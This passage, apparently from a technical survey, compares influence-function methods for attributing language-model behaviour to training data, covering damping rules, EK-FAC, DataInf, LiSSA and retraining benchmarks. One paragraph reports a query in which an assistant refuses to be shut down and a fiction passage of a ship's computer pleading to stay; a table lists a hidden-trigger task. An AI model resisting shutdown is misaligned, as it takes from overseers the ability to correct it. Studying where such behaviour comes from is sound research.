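Following the training path can matter more than the choice of curvature matrix. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it on 400 subsets. The LDS was 0.184 for TrackStar, which compresses gradients and uses a cruder curvature matrix, and 0.257 for EK-FAC. Of the two methods that follow the training path, SOURCE reached 0.387 and MAGIC reached 0.983. No improvement to the Hessian at a single checkpoint has come close to MAGIC's score.

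The choice of loss can matter as much. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught invented facts to a language model with 4 billion parameters, then tested whether attribution methods could find the documents it had learned them from. The cross-entropy gradient for a word contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the word's predicted probability, so it is close to zero when the model already predicts the word with confidence, even if that word states the fact. Yu and colleagues removed this factor by using the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), as the loss when computing gradients.

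In one setting with 50 documents per fact and many distracting documents, the plain gradient dot product found 1% of the correct documents. Changing the loss alone raised this to 35%, and keeping only the ten highest-scoring words in each document alone raised it to 30%. Both changes together raised it to 100% without a Hessian. These figures measure retrieval. On a separate benchmark with retraining, changing the loss also improved the results for EK-FAC, the gradient dot product and a third method, by a factor of up to 4.9.

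## Damping in language models (2023 to 2026)

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to estimate influence in four pretrained language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Until then, the largest models analysed with influence functions had 300 million parameters. For a given prompt and completion, they looked for the training sequences that most raised the log-probability of the completion. They counted influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers and treated the attention weights and embeddings as fixed.

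EK-FAC makes the inverse quick to compute, so most of the computation goes into the training gradients. Calculating them for a whole pretraining dataset takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens for many queries at once, or used keyword matching to pick 10,000 candidates for a single query.

One query was a dialogue in which an assistant refuses to be shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the dialogue but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a passage of fiction in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

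"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (Grosse et al., 2023) sets the damping δ in each layer to a tenth of that layer's mean EK-FAC eigenvalue. It checks the estimates against the PBRF for 500 random training examples, on small networks and on an 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC and LiSSA agreed with the PBRF about equally well, and both agreed with it more closely than the plain gradient dot product did.

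This is good evidence that EK-FAC can replace a slow solver, but weak evidence that δ was well chosen, because the PBRF contains the same δ. There was no such check on the three larger models, and no comparison with retraining for any of them.

### When damping takes over

Very strong damping turns an influence score into a gradient dot product. When δ is much larger than every eigenvalue e, every weight 1/(e + δ) is close to 1/δ, so the damped inverse is close to I/δ.

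Setting the damping term δ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue can damp most directions heavily, because a few large eigenvalues can pull the mean far above a typical one. If 1% of a layer's directions account for 99% of its total curvature, the other directions have an average eigenvalue of about a hundredth of the mean, which is a tenth of δ.

Take a layer with eigenvalues of 3, 0.01 and 0.001. Their mean is about 1, so the rule gives δ = 0.1, which is larger than two of the three. These are the weights in the inverse:

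| Eigenvalue | No damping | δ = 0.1 | δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.077 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.1 | 0.100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.100 |

At δ = 0.1, the two flatter directions have almost the same weight, although their exact weights differ by a factor of ten. The steepest direction still has only about a thirtieth of their weight. At δ = 10, the matrix is nearly a multiple of the identity.

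The effect on a score also depends on where the gradients lie. For cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton Hessian equals the average outer product of the gradients with themselves, provided the labels are sampled from the model's own predictions. A gradient's squared component along a direction with eigenvalue e then averages e, so that direction contributes e/(e + δ) on average to an example's influence on itself. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, use this ratio to decide which directions to keep when compressing gradients. In the three-eigenvalue layer, the average contributions divide up as follows:

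| Eigenvalue | No damping | δ = 0.1 | δ = 10 | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 91% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.001 | 33% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Without damping, the influence score weights every direction equally, however flat, whereas the dot product depends almost entirely on the steepest one. A damped score falls between the two, and the damping term δ can exceed nearly all of a model's eigenvalues without reducing the score to a dot product. For example, with δ = 0.1, directions with eigenvalues of 300 and 3 contribute 1.00 and 0.97, but in a dot product the first contributes 100 times as much as the second. This would explain how EK-FAC could beat the dot product in Grosse and colleagues' tests even if δ was larger than most of the eigenvalues.

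Setting δ separately for each layer also affects how much each layer contributes to the score. Even if damping were much larger than the curvature in every layer, the score would be a sum of the layers' dot products, each divided by that layer's δ. A layer with a hundredth of another's average curvature would therefore count 100 times as much per unit of dot product.

### Fine-tuned models where the inverse made little difference

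Many experiments on larger language models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, proposed a fast influence estimate for such models. They start from the empirical Fisher, the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the training gradients gᵢ, and swap the order of averaging and inverting:

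(average of gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹ ≈ average of (gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹

Each matrix on the right has a simple exact inverse, so the method, DataInf, needs no iterative solver. But the swap can change the result a lot. Suppose a layer has 10,000 parameters, all the training gradients have the same length, and each has half its squared length along one shared direction. With δ at a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, the left-hand side gives the shared direction about 1/50,000 of the weight it gives a completely flat direction, while the right-hand side gives it about half the weight of a flat direction. DataInf can therefore be much closer to a gradient dot product than the formula it approximates is.

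Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on DataInf's error that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so they recommend the method for LoRA. On RoBERTa-large, with LoRA matrices of rank 1, 2 and 4, DataInf's scores correlated more strongly with those from the exact damped formula than did scores from LiSSA or the dot product. The comparison did not test how well the damped formula predicts the results of retraining.

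Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, report that on Kwon and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, iterative inversion gave the same results as using the identity matrix. They attribute this to damping, but early stopping could also explain it. Kwon and colleagues ran the iterative solver, LiSSA, for only ten iterations. With a step size of 1, any direction whose eigenvalue plus damping (e + δ) is far below 0.1 then gets a weight of about 11, whatever its curvature. Stopping this early therefore acts like damping of about 0.1. If the mean eigenvalue were 0.000006, as Klochkov and Liu measured for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, damping set to a tenth of the mean would be 0.0000006, less than a hundred-thousandth of the effective damping from early stopping.

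Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found the same pattern in two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Mistral, fine-tuned with LoRA. They gave each model a test prompt and checked whether the top-ranked training example was of the right kind. In one task, for instance, the model had produced a harmful answer, and the right kind was a harmful training example. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

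| Task | Model | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Similar representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples (half the data) | Llama-2 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples (a quarter) | Llama-2 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Sentence transformations | Llama-2 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Sentence transformations | Mistral | 54.0 | 54.1 | 32.0 | 100 |
| Three hidden triggers | Mistral | 39.0 | 39.0 | 31.0 | 100 |

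Across all tasks and both measures of success, LiSSA and the dot product differed by at most one percentage point in 33 of 36 comparisons. For Mistral, they never differed by more than 0.1 points. The inverse Hessian was adding almost nothing, but these results alone can't establish whether the cause was strong damping or a solver that stopped too soon. DataInf did differ from the dot product, sometimes doing better and sometimes worse.

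The last column comes from a gradient-free method that compares the model's internal representations of the training and test examples. It did far better than the influence estimates on most of these tasks. But the test assumes that the most influential training example is of the same kind as the test example, and Li and colleagues did not check this by retraining the models without the top-ranked examples.

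### Is the identity matrix good enough?

Grünefeld and colleagues estimate how uncertain a prediction is, which requires the covariance of the parameters, a matrix closely related to the inverse Hessian. They argue that the identity is a reasonable approximation to this covariance in large models. Most of the Hessian's eigenvalues in a deep network are near zero, so the damping added for stability determines the inverse in most directions. Weight decay also supports the approximation, since it corresponds to a prior that is equally wide in every direction.

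They also warn that curvature estimated from the wrong data can be worse than none. They fine-tuned a DistilBERT model to sort newsgroup posts into 20 classes, then estimated several Hessians, each from posts on a single broad topic. When these Hessians were used to rank test posts by uncertainty, the rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.920 to 0.962 with the ranking from the full-data Hessian. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which contains no curvature information, gave a higher correlation of 0.979.

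This argument is weaker for influence functions than for uncertainty, because anyone scoring training examples can access at least some of the training data and can usually draw a representative sample from it. In the newsgroup experiment, such a sample gave more consistent results across topics than the identity did.

Uncertainty estimates also multiply the matrix by the same gradient on both sides, so every direction adds a positive amount. Influence uses two different gradients, so contributions from different directions can cancel. Suppose the components of a training gradient and a test gradient multiply to 0.5 along the direction with eigenvalue 3 and to −0.02 along the direction with eigenvalue 0.001. The dot product of the gradients is 0.48, but with δ = 0.1 the influence score is −0.04, which has the opposite sign.

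Retrieval tests also give reasons to keep the curvature. In one of the tasks that Yu and colleagues built from invented facts, each fact was a function with a fixed output. With one document per function, EK-FAC found 70% of the correct documents, and with 50 it found 45%. The dot product stayed below 35% throughout. On a second task, with invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method exceeded 32%. (The choice of matrix was not the only obstacle, since the dot product reached 100% in one setting after they changed the loss and also kept only each document's highest-scoring words.)

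The argument for replacing the damped inverse with the identity also depends on the chosen damping, δ. If δ is large enough that the inverse is close to I/δ, the identity approximates the damped formula well, but the formula might have predicted the results of retraining more accurately with a smaller δ.

### Choosing δ

Setting δ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue has become a common default. Kwon and colleagues also use it, computing the mean eigenvalue as the average squared length of the gradients divided by the number of parameters in the layer. This rule adjusts δ to the scale of the loss. Summing the loss over 512 tokens instead of averaging it multiplies every eigenvalue by 512. A fixed δ would then be 512 times weaker relative to the curvature, whereas a δ set as a fraction of the mean would also grow by 512.

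The disadvantage is that the largest eigenvalues determine the damping for all the others. In the three-eigenvalue layer, raising the largest from 3 to 6 would double δ, even though the flatter directions had not changed. There is also no theoretical reason to choose a tenth over a hundredth.

A more direct approach is to tune δ against retrained models. Researchers can compute the linear datamodeling score for several values of δ and keep the value that scores highest. With EK-FAC, trying another value does not require a new estimate of the curvature, so nearly all the compute goes to retraining. The final score should come from subsets not used for tuning, since otherwise it will be slightly too high. The score depends only on ranks, so it can't be used to check whether δ has made the estimates too small.

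Tuning against the PBRF would avoid retraining on subsets, but stronger damping makes the PBRF easier to match, so tuning this way would favour very large values of δ. SOURCE avoids the choice by deriving its damping from the learning rate and the number of training steps. A researcher who has a set of training examples already known to be relevant can instead pick the δ that best recovers them.

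### Models trained with and without chosen sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues built a test of this kind for pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them from scratch without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern. They tested whether influence scores would identify the removed sentences in cases where a model could tell a correct sentence from an incorrect one only if it had seen them in training.

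They studied four patterns:

- *There* with quantifiers: "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars".
- Negative polarity items: "I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore".
- Question-word order: "Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?".
- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself".

For each pair, they subtracted a training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one, and ranked 5 million training sentences by the difference. They compared three treatments of curvature. GradSim uses the identity, TrackStar uses a compressed empirical Fisher, and the third is K-FAC with damping of a tenth of the mean eigenvalue. All three compress the gradients and scale them to unit length. For the largest models, these are the models' accuracies and the share of the top ten sentences that contained the pattern, all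 in per cent:

| Pattern | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, pattern removed | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *There* with quantifiers | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Question-word order | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC scored highest on every pattern and averaged 54%, while TrackStar and GradSim each averaged about 40%. TrackStar did much worse than GradSim on question-word order, although Sindlinger and colleagues describe GradSim as consistently the weakest. Overall, TrackStar, with its cruder curvature matrix, was therefore no better than GradSim, which uses no curvature information. A keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, so difficulty finding the relevant sentences does not explain the low scores in the last row.

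Some sentences counted as misses were probably relevant. The filter for question-word order caught only 62% of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample, so the rest would count as misses if a method ranked them highly. Many other misses were related to the pattern, such as "the boy hurt his knee" when the pattern was a reflexive.

The methods found facts less reliably. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities in a fact, such as a country and its capital, and TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC. This part of the test is also noisier. The models trained on Wikipedia got 261 facts right only when the relevant sentences were in the training data, but got another 158 right only when they were removed. Each model saw its data in a different order, and removing one fact can make another easier to answer, so a fair number of the 261 may have changed for reasons other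 than the missing sentences.

For the grammatical patterns, Sindlinger and colleagues also varied the damping, using a smaller sample of 500,000 sentences. These are the average percentages of relevant sentences in the top ten:

| Method | δ = 0.01 × mean | δ = 0.1 × mean |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 55.4 | 56.1 |
| K-FAC | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| K-FAC, each factor damped separately | 52.7 | 54.1 |

Changing δ tenfold moved the averages by at most 1.4 points and any single pattern by at most 3.6. K-FAC and GradSim differed by about 14 points. GradSim is roughly equivalent to K-FAC with extremely strong damping, apart from how the layers are weighted, so results should get worse somewhere above a tenth of the mean. The study tested no values in that range, and none below a hundredth of the mean, where noise in the flattest directions might start to matter.

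The main experiments use the version in the last row of the table, which adds damping to each of K-FAC's two small matrices before combining them. Suppose both matrices have a mean eigenvalue of 1 and the setting is 0.1. A direction with an eigenvalue of 0 in both matrices gets damping of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, a tenth of the usual 0.1. A direction with an eigenvalue of 10 in one and 0 in the other gets 10.1 × 0.1 = 1.01, about ten times the usual amount. Two studies that both report a setting of 0.1 may therefore apply quite different amounts of damping.

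Compression changed the rankings more than damping changed the success rates. Sindlinger and colleagues tested the compression method that Grosse and colleagues had used for their largest models, which stores each query's gradients as low-rank matrices. Its rankings had Spearman correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from the other versions, but its share of relevant sentences was at most 6 points below the best. The comparison used only 16 sentence pairs per pattern. Grosse and colleagues had found that the same compression caused negligible error, but they compared it with uncompressed gradients.

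These experiments do not show how weight decay affects influence estimates in language models. Sindlinger and colleagues trained every model with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.01. Grosse and colleagues analysed existing language models, and for the small networks in their PBRF tests they chose the L2 penalty that gave the lowest validation loss. A direct test would require training the same language model at several values of λ, including zero, and retraining each version on random subsets with its own λ. It would also require tuning δ separately for each version, partly because AdamW's decay does not simply add λI to the Hessian. Otherwise, weight decay might appear to help only because the default δ suited one of the models better.
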